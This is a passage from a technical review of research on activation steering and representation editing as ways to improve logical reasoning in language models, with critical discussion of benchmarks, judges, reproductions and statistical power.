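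Other teams removed the content before judging the form. In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each argument with the letters A, B and C, and a program then looked up whether the form was valid. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) used a similar table of the 24 valid forms. Both systems got perfect scores in English. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) used a 4-billion-parameter model to translate sentences into logical formulas for an automatic theorem prover. *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changed the training data instead, fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on arguments with real words and arguments with placeholders.

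| System, English part | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues: fine-tuned classifier | 100% | 0 |
| Muhamad and colleagues: rewriting and lookup | 100% | 0 |
| Muhamad and colleagues: Gemini 3 Flash answering directly | 98.43% | 2.13 |
| Li, Yang and colleagues: fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B | 96.34% | 2.15 |
| Kartáč and colleagues: translation and theorem prover | 95.29% | 3.21 |

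Training did not always work this well. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes small models trained on a mixture of English and logical notation, the best of which reached a combined score of 27.80 out of 100. Chowdhury, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) were the only team here to compare activation steering directly with prompting and fine-tuning. Their best result, reported in *AbstractReasoner at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, came from fine-tuning combined with an optimised prompt.

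Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B reached 96.34% accuracy, about the same as with Abstractors (roughly 96%) and higher than with a fixed vector (89.90%), although the test sets differ. On current evidence, steering that uses labelled examples can do about as well as training, but not clearly better. A good recent model needs neither. Gemini 3 Flash judged almost every English argument correctly without any help.

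The test was also too small to detect modest biases. It had 191 English arguments, or about 48 of each kind. Kartáč and colleagues show that a model with the same accuracy $a$ on all four kinds, and therefore no real content effect, should still have a measured effect of about

$$200\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{\pi N}}$$

with $N$ arguments of each kind. For an accuracy of 98%, this is about 2.3. Only four of the submissions had an effect significantly larger than chance would produce. The same reasoning applies to Valentino and colleagues' best ratio, which comes from a content effect of 0.96 in Qwen2.5 7B. With 600 arguments of each kind, an unbiased model of the same accuracy would be expected to score above 1, so the figure cannot be told apart from zero, and the enormous ratio it produces has little meaning.

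### Other ways to write the same argument

A perfect score on syllogisms is weak evidence that a model judges arguments by their form, because there are only 256 forms, 24 of them valid, and a system can learn the whole list. A model that judged by form should also give the same answer when someone replaces a premise with an equivalent one, such as "if it rains, the match is off" with "either it doesn't rain or the match is off".

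Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this on multi-step problems in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next 80B, all released in 2025, changed between 21% and 37.5% of their answers after such rewriting, about 20 percentage points more than when they answered the same question again. Adding the rules of equivalence to the prompt raised Gemini's accuracy on the rewritten problems from 67.7% to 70.4% and slightly lowered Qwen's.

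As a remedy, Liu, Dong and colleagues propose computing the form outside the model. A program turns each problem into a diagram of yes-or-no branches that is identical for all equivalent versions. A second network encodes the diagram as a vector, and the language model learns to use this vector in some of its layers. This made answers more consistent and helped with logical forms that did not occur in training. Like steering, the method feeds a vector into the middle of the model, but the vector contains the structure of the particular problem instead of a preference for one verdict.

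## Can editing a "logic" representation make a model draw valid conclusions?

Drawing a conclusion is harder than judging one, because the model has to write a whole sentence that follows from the premises. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, a steering vector only had to flip a one-word verdict. Wu, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Content-free Logical Modification of Large Language Model*, tried to improve the conclusions a model writes. Their method, the Logic Control Framework (LCF), uses an edit that changes the logic of a text without changing its subject.

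### Splitting an activation into content and logic

LCF edits the output of an attention or feed-forward block. Two small neural networks read this output, $h$. One turns it into a content vector $c$ and the other into a logic vector $l$. A third network, the decoder, learns to rebuild $h$ from the two. With all three trained, the edit has four steps:

1. Average the logic vectors of valid training examples and subtract the average for invalid ones. The result, $V$, is a difference in means in the logic space.
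2. Compute $c$ and $l$ for the new text and add $V$ to $l$.
3. Let the decoder combine the unchanged $c$ with $l + V$ into a target $\hat h$.
4. Move $h$ a fixed distance $\eta$ towards the target:

$$h' = h + \eta\,\frac{\hat h - h}{\lVert \hat h - h \rVert}.$$

Suppose that $h$ has only two numbers, and the networks treat the first as content and the second as logic. Valid examples average 2 on the second number and invalid ones −1, so $V = 3$. For $h = (3, 1)$ the target is $(3, 4)$, and with $\eta = 0.5$ the edited vector is $(3, 1.5)$. The real networks are nonlinear, so the direction of the edit varies with the activation even though $V$ is fixed. If $\hat h$ differs from $h$ partly because the decoder rebuilds the text badly, the edit also moves $h$ towards that error.

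The training has to make the logic vectors about logic. It does this with a contrastive loss, which rewards similar logic vectors for two valid examples $x$ and $y$ and penalises similarity between $y$ and any invalid example $z_j$:

$$-\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(x,y)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(x,y)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\text{sim}(z_j,y)/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$ and a single invalid example, the loss is 0.13 when the similarity is 0.8 to the valid example and 0.6 to the invalid one. It falls to 0.0003 when the similarities are 0.9 and 0.1. A second loss, with the valid and invalid roles swapped, pulls the invalid examples together.

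To keep logic out of the content vector, Wu and colleagues use pairs of texts that have the same premises but differ in whether the conclusion is valid. The decoder has to rebuild the invalid text from the content of the valid text and the logic of the invalid one, and vice versa. The decoder can do this only if the two content vectors are interchangeable.

### A dataset of fallacies

The examples come from LFUD, a dataset that Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reason from Fallacy*. They collected 67 simple statements. GPT-4 then wrote twelve fallacious arguments around each statement, one per type of fallacy, and people proofread the resulting 804 arguments. For example, GPT-4 turned a statement about Peter's visit to China into the argument that all Europeans have been to China because Peter, a European, has.

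One of the twelve types is the deductive fallacy, the kind of error that syllogisms test. The others include attacks on a person, appeals to popularity and false dilemmas. A "valid" conclusion in this work is therefore roughly one reached without a fallacy, a looser standard than in the studies of syllogisms.

Wu and colleagues trained on 540 of the arguments and tested on 204 based on other statements. LFUD has no valid counterparts for its fallacies, so they had GPT-3.5 write a valid conclusion for each training example and revised these conclusions by hand. They edited only the ten attention or feed-forward blocks where valid and invalid examples were easiest to tell apart.

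### Two judges and a 96.56% score

In the first of two tasks, a model received premises and wrote a conclusion. Two models then judged whether the conclusion was valid: GPT-4 and a Llama 2 model that Wu and colleagues had trained to recognise LFUD's twelve fallacies. In the second task, fallacy identification, the model chose among one valid conclusion, two invalid ones and "I have no comment". The table shows the percentages before and after the edit.

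| Model | Valid according to GPT-4 | Valid according to the trained judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.6 → 83.8 | 58.8 → 96.6 | 51.5 → 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.6 → 82.8 | 51.5 → 93.1 | 50.0 → 77.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 72.5 → 78.9 | 58.8 → 75.0 | 49.0 → 71.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.9 → 85.7 | 67.6 → 94.6 | 57.8 → 74.0 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 74.5 → 77.9 | 52.9 → 93.6 | 47.5 → 73.0 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 78.3 → 81.9 | 68.6 → 91.2 | 50.5 → 66.2 |

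The headline figure of 96.56% for Llama 2 comes from the trained judge, while GPT-4 scored the same model at 83.82%. For ChatGLM3, the gain was 41 points according to the trained judge and 3 according to GPT-4. Four of the six gains measured with GPT-4 are below 7 points. With 204 test items, chance alone could produce any one of these four, but it is less likely to produce gains in all six cases.

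It is unclear which judge's scores are closer to the truth. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4 is 80% accurate and that the trained judge, which they checked by hand, is over 90% accurate. If GPT-4 rejects one valid conclusion in five, even a perfect model would score only 80%, so the trained judge's higher scores could still be right. But the trained judge specialises in the same dataset that the edit was learned from. A superficial difference between LFUD's fallacies and the valid conclusions could therefore raise the trained judge's scores, even if it has nothing to do with logic.

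Ordinary fine-tuning brought Llama 2 to 79.9% with GPT-4 as the judge and 78.4% with the trained judge. LCF therefore beats fine-tuning by 4 or 18 points, depending on the judge.

### Valid or merely cautious?

The published examples suggest that the difference might be one of certainty, and Wu and colleagues describe the edited answers as less absolute. From the premise that nobody has ever seen Brenda not practising the violin, Llama 2 concluded that she is an excellent violinist. After the edit, it concluded that she is likely to be a skilled one, which doesn't follow either. From the premise that many people think the garden needs watering, the original model concluded that it does, and the edited model concluded that it may.

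Reversing the edit lowered the share of valid conclusions by 21 to 42 points compared with the unedited models. In one example, Anna says she finished a report on time, but she took a nap that afternoon and is described in the premises as a slacker. The reversed edit led to the conclusion that she is not trustworthy, and the normal edit to the conclusion that her claim may not be entirely accurate because of the nap. The main difference is again how confident the conclusion sounds.

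Caution has some logical value, since a weaker claim follows from more premises than a stronger one. But every test premise comes from a fallacious argument, so the tempting conclusion is nearly always wrong, and a model that hedges everything would do well. Hedging would be a mistake where a firm conclusion does follow from the premises, but the test includes no such cases.

Wu and colleagues also tried removing parts of the training, and the results give another reason for doubt. Without the contrastive loss, Llama 2 still wrote valid conclusions 93.6% of the time according to the trained judge, so this score hardly depends on a logic space that separates valid from invalid examples. Accuracy on the multiple-choice fallacy identification task does depend on it. Removing the contrastive loss lowered that accuracy from 75.0% to 51.5%, the same as without LCF. Fallacy identification is therefore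 better evidence for the method, though it tests whether the model can choose a conclusion rather than draw one. It also required a much larger edit, with $\eta$ at 4.5 instead of 0.5.

### The reproduction

Cho and Kweon found no public code for LCF, so they rebuilt it from the paper's description. They tested fallacy identification in three of the original models and in Qwen3 8B. In the table, the margin is the probability the model gives to the valid option minus the probability it gives to the others, in percentage points. The p-value is for the change in this margin.

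| Model | Accuracy | Margin | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 29.9% → 31.4% | 6.1 → 7.8 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.4% → 27.0% | 10.5 → 2.4 | below 0.001 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.3% → 27.5% | 14.2 → 3.2 | 0.002 |
| Vicuna 7B | 40.7% → 40.2% | 19.2 → 18.4 | 0.20 |

No model improved significantly, and two became significantly worse. The Vicuna result comes from a separate implementation, so its margins are not comparable with the others. Qwen3's small gain recurred when Cho and Kweon retrained the networks with each of five random seeds, so it isn't an accident of training. But it comes from a few test items, and the margin fell when they tried the same method on FOLIO, a public set of logic problems.

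Written conclusions did not improve either, with GPT-4 as the judge. The trained judge used for the 96.56% figure is not public, and Cho and Kweon's substitute was useless because it accepted every conclusion that one of the models wrote. They found no evidence of fabrication, but nobody outside the original team can check the figure.

Their test, however, differs from the original. Unedited Llama 2 chose correctly 51.5% of the time in the original study but only 32.4% in theirs, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Its margin was slightly negative in the original study and clearly positive in theirs. The two studies must therefore have built or scored the options differently, so the method's failure on their test doesn't show that the original result was wrong. Two further tests used Korean legal texts. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 62.5% on one and rose from 60.0% to 67.5% on the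 other. Each test had 40 items, so the fall amounts to four answers and the rise to three.

### What did the probe read?

Cho and Kweon also tested whether the activations contain a direction for validity. A linear probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an accuracy of 0.82 at the best attention or feed-forward block. When they pooled the activations from all the layers that LCF edits, accuracy dropped to 0.52, which is chance. For comparison, a probe for suicide risk in social media posts reached 0.95. They conclude that models encode meaning strongly but logical validity only weakly and in few places.

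They then steered along the best direction they had found, with strengths from 0 to 4. In Qwen3 the margin stayed near 4 up to a strength of 2 and fell to 2.4 at a strength of 4. In Llama 2 it fell steadily from 4.9 to 1.9. Steering along a random direction of the same length reduced the margins to 2.1 and 1.8 respectively, so the "validity" direction had no more effect than any disturbance of that size would. Applying the full LCF edit only at the best block did not change the margins. Validity therefore appears to be decodable but not controllable.

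It is less clean than it looks, because of the labels. GPT-4o mini wrote the valid conclusions for this study, and no person checked them. When Cho and Kweon showed a sample to another model, Claude, it accepted only 28% of the "valid" conclusions as strictly valid, and agreed that 95% of the invalid ones were invalid. A perfect detector of validity, by Claude's standard, would then match the labels in only

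$$\frac{0.28 + 0.95}{2} \approx 61.5\%$$

of cases. The probe matched them in 82%. So it must have read something besides strict validity, and the obvious candidate is style, since one model wrote the valid conclusions and another the fallacies. Cho and Kweon raise this possibility themselves.

If the direction partly represents the writing style of GPT-4o mini, that would help explain why it fails to improve reasoning. The same labels may also explain the low accuracy of the unedited models. If the options include these generated conclusions, a careful model should often choose "no comment" over a conclusion that is labeled valid but doesn't follow, and its answer would be scored as wrong.

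The comparison with suicide risk isn't matched either, because that probe had thousands of posts from a different source. The claim that validity is only weakly encoded also seems too broad. Kean and Boix-Adsera's experiment showed that the same Qwen3 8B has a usable representation of validity for arguments with a clear form. This doesn't settle whether the model has one that covers twelve kinds of everyday fallacy, which may have no single property in common.

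The reproduction is therefore good reason to doubt that LCF works reliably on new models and data, but it is much weaker evidence that no edit to a logic representation could work.

### Removing plausibility instead

Cho and Kweon next tried simpler steering with differences in means. Their version of K-CAST, which sets the steering using stored examples, made fallacy identification worse in both models they tried. The margin fell from 4.0 to 0.7 in Qwen3 and from 4.9 to 4.0 in Llama 2. The stored examples were short conclusions, quite unlike the test prompts, and the method steered at 98% of tokens. Their version also used the nearest stored examples to switch steering on or off at each token, whereas the original uses them to choose the sign of the steering.

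Cho and Kweon then wrote their own syllogisms, so that the examples used to build the vector would match those in the test. This time they removed the direction for plausibility instead of adding one for validity, and Qwen3's accuracy rose from 97.5% to 100%. They call this their first positive result from steering. The idea makes sense, since a model that can already judge form may do better when plausibility has less influence on its answers. But the test had 40 syllogisms, so the improvement is one answer. Llama 2 answered "no" to every syllogism, with or without steering, and stayed at 50%.

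### A parallel from medicine

Bad labels and small samples are less of a problem in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, in which Ming Liu tried to correct Llama 3.1 8B's errors on medical exam questions. The model reasoned step by step, and Liu sampled ten answers to each training question. If at least six were right, Liu labelled the long wrong answers "overthinking". The model could have avoided these errors, so they seem a promising target for steering.

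A probe on the last token of the finished answer separated overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing "other". Another probe separated overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. Liu then tried 29 settings of fixed linear steering on 1,273 new questions, varying the vector, the layers and the strength, and none reliably improved accuracy. The main method changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4.

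In a rerun with full texts, steering with the vectors changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, and harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones. Adding the direction that all types of error share lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, even though that direction points from the average wrong answer to the average right one.

Liu's explanation is that the signal overlaps with what the model needs for the task. About 88% of the overthinking vector, measured by squared length, lies along this shared direction. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference on a smaller set of questions. As a check, Liu used the same code to steer refusals, whose direction hardly overlaps with the errors. At the best setting, the model refused 9 of 50 borderline requests instead of 4. This compares only two properties,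 though, and Liu notes that the data also fit a simpler explanation, that correct reasoning itself requires the "overthinking" direction.

Timing may matter as much as overlap. A probe applied at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, could barely predict overthinking (54.4%, where chance is 50%). The signal appears while the model writes, so a probe that reads the finished answer may detect a mistake the model has already written.

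A small neural network that computed a different edit for each activation did better, raising accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7%. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong. So the failure came partly from using fixed vectors, which is also why LCF's nonlinear networks were a reasonable idea. Even without steering, accuracy was 5.5 points higher when the model answered only the 60% of questions on which a probe for correctness was most confident.

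Vankadar's *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports a similar gap for medical hallucinations, which are easy to detect in the activations but hard to correct by steering the neurons most associated with them.

### From decodable to controllable

Part of the confusion arises because calling a property "decodable" is a weak claim. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A property is weakly decodable if a probe works on new examples of the same kind as its training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right answer when someone changes the input so that the property changes. Even a strongly decodable property may not be steerable, which requires that moving the activation until the probe outputs the new value makes the model behave as it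 would on the changed input. Cho and Kweon's validity probe passed only the weak test, which a probe can pass by detecting a difference in writing style.

Some of the gap can be predicted from how a property relates to the output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the logit lens, which multiplies activations from earlier layers directly by the output word embeddings, to measure how often the correct next word already ranked first. Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts in five models, the best layer's score correlated between 0.86 and 0.91 with how well steering worked. An ordinary probe's accuracy did not predict where steering would work. It was above 93% at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering the early layers did nothing. Adding a vector for "Paris" at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, but adding it at layer 13 had no effect.

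This measure is a poor guide for reasoning, because a direction that scores well may change the answer without changing the inference behind it. Steering can also work without a good score. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which carry a task from worked examples over to a new prompt. They often worked even when the logit lens could not find the right answer at any layer. The logit lens found the answer but steering failed in only 3 of 72 cases.

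A direct test of whether an edit makes a model draw valid conclusions would need pairs of inferences, one valid and one invalid. For example, the rule "If the alarm rings, the guard wakes up" and the premise "The alarm rings" imply that the guard wakes up, but the same rule and the premise "The guard wakes up" don't imply that the alarm rang. After an edit that improves its logic, the model should still conclude without hedging that the guard wakes up in the first case, and should no longer conclude that the alarm rang in the second. An edit that only makes the model cautious would add "may" to both conclusions.

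## Can steering improve reasoning over many steps?

A model that solves a problem step by step can fail by drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow. It can also have every fact it needs but repeat itself, follow irrelevant leads or stop too soon. Steering could improve the final answers by reducing either kind of failure, but only reducing the first kind would change which inferences the model draws. Reducing the second changes how much the model writes, or in what style, and lets it use an ability it already had.

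Most studies report final accuracy, which doesn't show whether steering gave the model a new ability or drew out one it already had. Comparisons with other methods can help. If a few worked examples in the prompt or a vote over several sampled answers brings the same gain, the model probably already had the ability. If a random vector of the same length brings the same gain, the steering direction has no special meaning.

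### A subspace shared by English and logic

Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, tried to strengthen the logic itself. They start from the fact that one can write the same proof in English and in symbols, where $\forall x$ means "for every $x$":

| English | Symbols |
|---|---|
| Rex is a dog. | $\text{dog}(\text{Rex})$ |
| All dogs are animals. | $\forall x\,(\text{dog}(x) \to \text{animal}(x))$ |
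| So Rex is an animal. | $\text{animal}(\text{Rex})$ |

Whatever the model's activations for the two versions have in common might be the reasoning, independent of the notation. To find it, Fang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on many English proofs and average the activations at one layer over the tokens of each proof. Do the same for the symbolic versions. This gives two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per problem.
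2. Compress each table to the directions in which its rows vary most, keeping 98% of the variance.
3. Find a direction $a$ for $X$ and a direction $b$ for $Y$ such that the values $Xa$ and $Yb$ correlate as strongly as possible over all problems. Then find the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on up to 32 pairs.
4. Translate the 32 directions for English back into the full activation space, and replace them with 32 directions at right angles that span the same subspace.

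The third step is canonical correlation analysis. Correlation ignores scale, so values of 1, 2 and 3 in English would correlate perfectly with values of 10, 20 and 30 in symbols.

If the columns of $U$ are the final directions, $UU^{\top}h$ is the part of an activation $h$ that lies in the shared subspace. While the model writes its reasoning, the method strengthens this part at one layer:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{UU^{\top}h}{\lVert UU^{\top}h\rVert}.$$

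Suppose $h = (3, 4, 12)$, which has length 13, and the first two numbers make up the subspace. With a steering strength $\lambda$ of 0.1, the edit adds a vector of length 1.3 in the direction of $(3, 4, 0)$, which gives $(3.78, 5.04, 12)$. The first two numbers both grow by 26%. The edit therefore adapts to each activation, but at this layer it can only amplify what is already in the subspace. If $(3, 4)$ stood for a wrong conclusion, steering would strengthen it.

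### Gains over unsteered reasoning

Fang and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on four benchmarks. FOLIO has 203 test problems with everyday premises, and ProntoQA has five-step deductions about invented categories such as "wumpus". ProofWriter has three-step deductions from facts and rules. Its closed-world version treats any statement the facts and rules don't establish as false, while its open-world version allows such a statement to be unknown.

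The table shows accuracy averaged over the five models. All methods used chain of thought. The third column adds three worked examples to the prompt, and the fourth combines three sampled answers.

| Benchmark | Unsteered | Three examples | Three samples | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 53.3% | 58.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| ProntoQA | 63.2% | 66.3% | 68.8% | 68.9% |
| ProofWriter, closed-world | 56.7% | 64.6% | 57.2% | 59.8% |
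| ProofWriter, open-world | 50.6% | 60.8% | 53.6% | 53.9% |

Steering beat unsteered reasoning in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.6 to 11 points. The largest gain was on ProntoQA, where Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini went from 59.6% to 70.6%. Many of the smaller gains could individually be due to chance, but chance alone would be very unlikely to produce gains in all 20 combinations. Fang and colleagues also chose the steering layer and strength on separate problems. Qwen3 4B, a newer model trained for reasoning, went from 87.2% to 93.2% on ProntoQA at the best of six steering strengths.

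However, a longer prompt with three worked examples beat steering in 11 of the 20 combinations and tied in one. Steering did better than three samples in 14 combinations, with about a third of the compute. Adding steering to either method can also give a small gain. For Llama 3.1 8B on ProntoQA, it raised accuracy with worked examples from 72.4% to 74.6%, and with three samples from 79.0% to 81.0%.

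### What the shared directions contain

Canonical correlation analysis finds anything that the two versions share, which includes words as well as logic. The symbolic proof about Rex, for example, contains the same name and categories as the English one. Fang and colleagues measured how much of each token's activation lies in the subspace, and the amount was highest for names and categories and much lower for negations and quantifiers such as "all". This casts doubt on their hypothesis that the subspace is independent of surface form. Replacing the words in the symbolic proofs with arbitrary letters would be a simple way to check.

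FOLIO comes without proofs, so Fang and colleagues used the premises and the hypothesis instead. They ended both versions with the correct verdict in English, such as "The hypothesis is True." This creates an additional problem, because the subspace could include a direction for the verdict. This doesn't reveal the answers to the test problems, but steering might amplify whichever verdict the model was already more likely to give.

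Random directions, tested on Llama 3.1 8B with ProntoQA, brought no systematic gain and often lowered accuracy. Steering with a negative strength in the shared subspace lowered it sharply. So the gain doesn't come from just any disturbance. But unlike random directions, the shared directions come from the part of the space where activations vary most. A better control would be a subspace learned from paired texts that involve no reasoning, such as English sentences and their French translations.

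The steered texts suggest how the method helps. On ProntoQA, steering shortened the answers that Llama 3.1 8B had got wrong by an average of 9.8 steps and lengthened those it had got right by an average of 2.1. In one example, the unsteered model found the key fact about a character called Polly, but then kept writing "we cannot conclude anything" and gave the wrong answer. The steered model wrote that Polly is a shumpus and shumpuses are not snowy, concluded that Polly is not snowy, and stopped.

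Steering could raise accuracy just by helping a model finish within 1,024 tokens, because longer answers counted as wrong. Suppose a model is right on 78.5% of the problems it finishes. If steering raised the share it finishes from 90% to 96%, its accuracy would rise from about 71% to 75%, even if its reasoning didn't improve. That is roughly the gain measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Fang and colleagues don't report how many answers exceeded the limit, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from finishing more problems. They do report a change of style, with more uses of "since" and "so" and fewer of "know" and "given".

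The subspace learned from ProntoQA also improved accuracy on two other reading tests that require logic. On LogiQA 2.0, which comes from Chinese civil service exams, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3 Mini gained 2.6 to 4.4 points, and on ReClor, Llama rose from 53.4% to 56.6%. Llama's accuracy hardly changed on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (from 65.2% to 65.0%). The gains on exam questions show that the method does more than exploit the phrasing of ProntoQA. However, they could also come from the models repeating themselves less and so finishing more answers within the token limit, which was the same in the LogiQA tests.

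Overall, these results are better evidence that steering helps models use the logic they have than that it changes their inferences.

### Correcting a translation into logic

Translation into first-order logic, the notation of the symbolic proofs, makes logical changes visible in the output. "Every dog chased a cat" normally means

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{dog}(x) \to \exists y\,(\text{cat}(y) \wedge \text{chased}(x, y))\big),$$

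where $\exists y$ means "there is a $y$" and $\wedge$ means "and". Each dog may have chased a different cat. With $\exists y$ at the front, the formula would instead say that all the dogs chased the same cat.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *LSEG* that a small drift in a model's activations can cause this kind of error. Their method rewords the input in ways that preserve its logic and averages the activations over the rewordings. It then compares the original activations with those for the rewordings to get a correction at each layer. In a simplified example, if the original activation is $(2, 5)$ and three rewordings give $(1, 3)$, $(2, 3)$ and $(3, 3)$, their average is $(2, 3)$ and the correction is $(0, -2)$. The method applies corrections only when the model seems unstable or overconfident based on its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the possible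 next tokens.

Huang and colleagues report that LSEG consistently produced more formulas equivalent to the reference translations than strong baselines did, on both FOLIO and MALLS, a second collection of sentences and formulas. However, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked part of both datasets by hand and found wrong formulas in about 39% of the FOLIO entries and 36% of the MALLS entries. When the reference is wrong, a better translation can receive a lower score.

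Of the methods in this section, LSEG comes closest to controlling logical content, because it can move a quantifier, which changes what follows from a sentence. But it steers only the translation of a premise, which comes before any inference. LSEG computes its correction from the model's activations for other wordings of the premise, so it can help only if the model handles those wordings well on average. Translating each rewording separately and keeping the most common formula might achieve something similar without steering.

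### Informal comments in formal proofs

Lean is a language for formal proofs in which a computer checks every step, so a proof can't pass just by sounding logical. *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving* (Kirtania and Iyer, 2025) steered three 7-billion-parameter models built for mathematics. The steering vector was the difference in mean activations at the last token between two sets of prompts for a proof step. The sets formed about 7,400 pairs, with one prompt in each pair including informal reasoning in English and the other omitting it. The vector thus represents a way of writing. Steered models add comments in English that explain what the next formal step should do.

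The main test was miniF2F, which has 244 theorems from competitions:

| Model | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B | 26.6% | 28.1% |
| InternLM2 7B | 28.7% | 32.4% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 48.2% | 66.4% |

The first two gains amount to about four and nine theorems. The third is much larger, but the study's figures for this model are hard to reconcile. In a comparison of layers that used a different search setting, the steered model proved between 49.5% and 51.6% of the theorems. The study reports 117 proofs for the unsteered model in one place and 128 in another. On PutnamBench, a set of harder competition problems, steering raised StepProver's total from 6 to 7 out of 657 and left InternLM2's at 4.

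Most of the new proofs were fairly short. The number of proofs with fewer than five steps rose from 76 to 94, while the number with more than 30 steps stayed at 11. Kirtania and Iyer suggest that informal reasoning adds noise to long proofs. Steering also led to more failures.

The paper reports that random vectors did not produce the improvement, but gives no figures. The steered model still did better than the unsteered one when both had the same larger search budget. The results do not include the obvious alternative of prompting the unsteered models to write informal comments. Fine-tuning did better than steering when it could adjust enough parameters, and worse otherwise.

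Some correct proofs contained wrong comments, so the vector may affect the formal steps directly as well as through the comments. A fixed vector can't identify which step is right, but it makes the model explain its reasoning and raises the probability of some valid proofs that the model would otherwise have missed.

### A vector for reasoning in general

Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, looked for a direction that separates good reasoning from bad. They recorded activations at the last token of correctly solved examples and compared them with activations from either wrong answers or strings of 75 random letters. The steering vector was usually the direction along which the differences between the two sets varied most, and they added it at the middle layer.

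Højer and colleagues had two small Pythia models complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave the groceries to". Mistral 7B answered simple deduction questions from the bAbI dataset and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Accuracy was higher with steering than without it on all three tasks, but Højer and colleagues show the gains only as curves, and those for GSM8K are jagged.

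It is doubtful that the "reasoning" vector represents reasoning. The best result on GSM8K came at a strength of −2.6, so the model did better when the vector was subtracted. This strength was chosen on the test problems, which makes the result a best case. The study reports no test of random vectors and no comparison with extra sampling or another prompt.

In one example, steering did change the inference. A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the question is how many bolts it takes in total. The unsteered model added 2 and ½ and answered 2.5. The steered model first wrote that half of 2 bolts is 1 bolt, and answered 3. In another example, however, steering at a strength of +3 turned a correct calculation into a wrong one. Any disturbance will improve some steps and worsen others.

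A vector computed from bAbI improved performance on GSM8K almost as much as one computed from GSM8K itself. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captures something reasoning tasks share. If it was computed by contrast with random letters, it could also capture the difference between ordinary text and gibberish. Even if the gains are real, a vector that works about as well for arithmetic as for questions about what animals fear is more likely to put the model in a generally useful state than to select particular inferences.

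### Making a model backtrack

Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared five reasoning models, all smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, with five ordinary models. The reasoning models wrote 27.6 sentences per answer, while the ordinary models wrote 14.4. They also used a larger share of their sentences to backtrack (drop one approach and try another), express uncertainty and test examples.

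To steer these behaviours, Venhoff and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the sentences in 500 chains of thought. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations over the labelled passages, including the token just before each passage, where the model selects its next behaviour. They then subtracted the average over the full dataset to get a steering vector. On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for backtracking, uncertainty or example testing increased that behaviour in three reasoning models, and subtracting the vector reduced it.

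This is control over how a model reasons. Venhoff and colleagues measured how often a behaviour occurs, not whether the answers improve, so backtracking from a correct approach would count as a success. Their main experiment compares adding a vector with subtracting it and with no steering, but doesn't include a prompt asking for the same behaviour. Deduction, where the model derives a conclusion from its current assumptions, was the only labelled category that could have shown control of an inference, but they left it out of the steering tests because all language models do it.

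*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a vector that produces backtracking, but not simply by making words like "Wait" more likely. The study computed the vector from a base model, which has not had the extra training in reasoning, and used it to make the trained reasoning model backtrack. The base model evidently already had a usable representation related to backtracking. A comparison with the output word embeddings showed that the vector did not favour words associated with backtracking. Vectors from later layers did favour such words but steered less effectively.

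*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that the extra training mainly teaches a model when to use particular reasoning behaviours. Its experiments use a form of conditional steering in which a base model writes the text and a classifier derived from a reasoning model determines when to add vectors for those behaviours. The vectors are trained to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token where the two disagree, so they may carry some of what the reasoning model has learned. The experiments therefore don't fully separate ability from timing.

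### Steering towards a useful next step

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, also steer only at certain points and choose the direction to suit the situation. They had Qwen3 models solve 200 mathematics problems and marked the points between steps where next-token entropy was in the top fifth. At each point, the model wrote 32 candidates for the next step, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 judged which ones made real progress.

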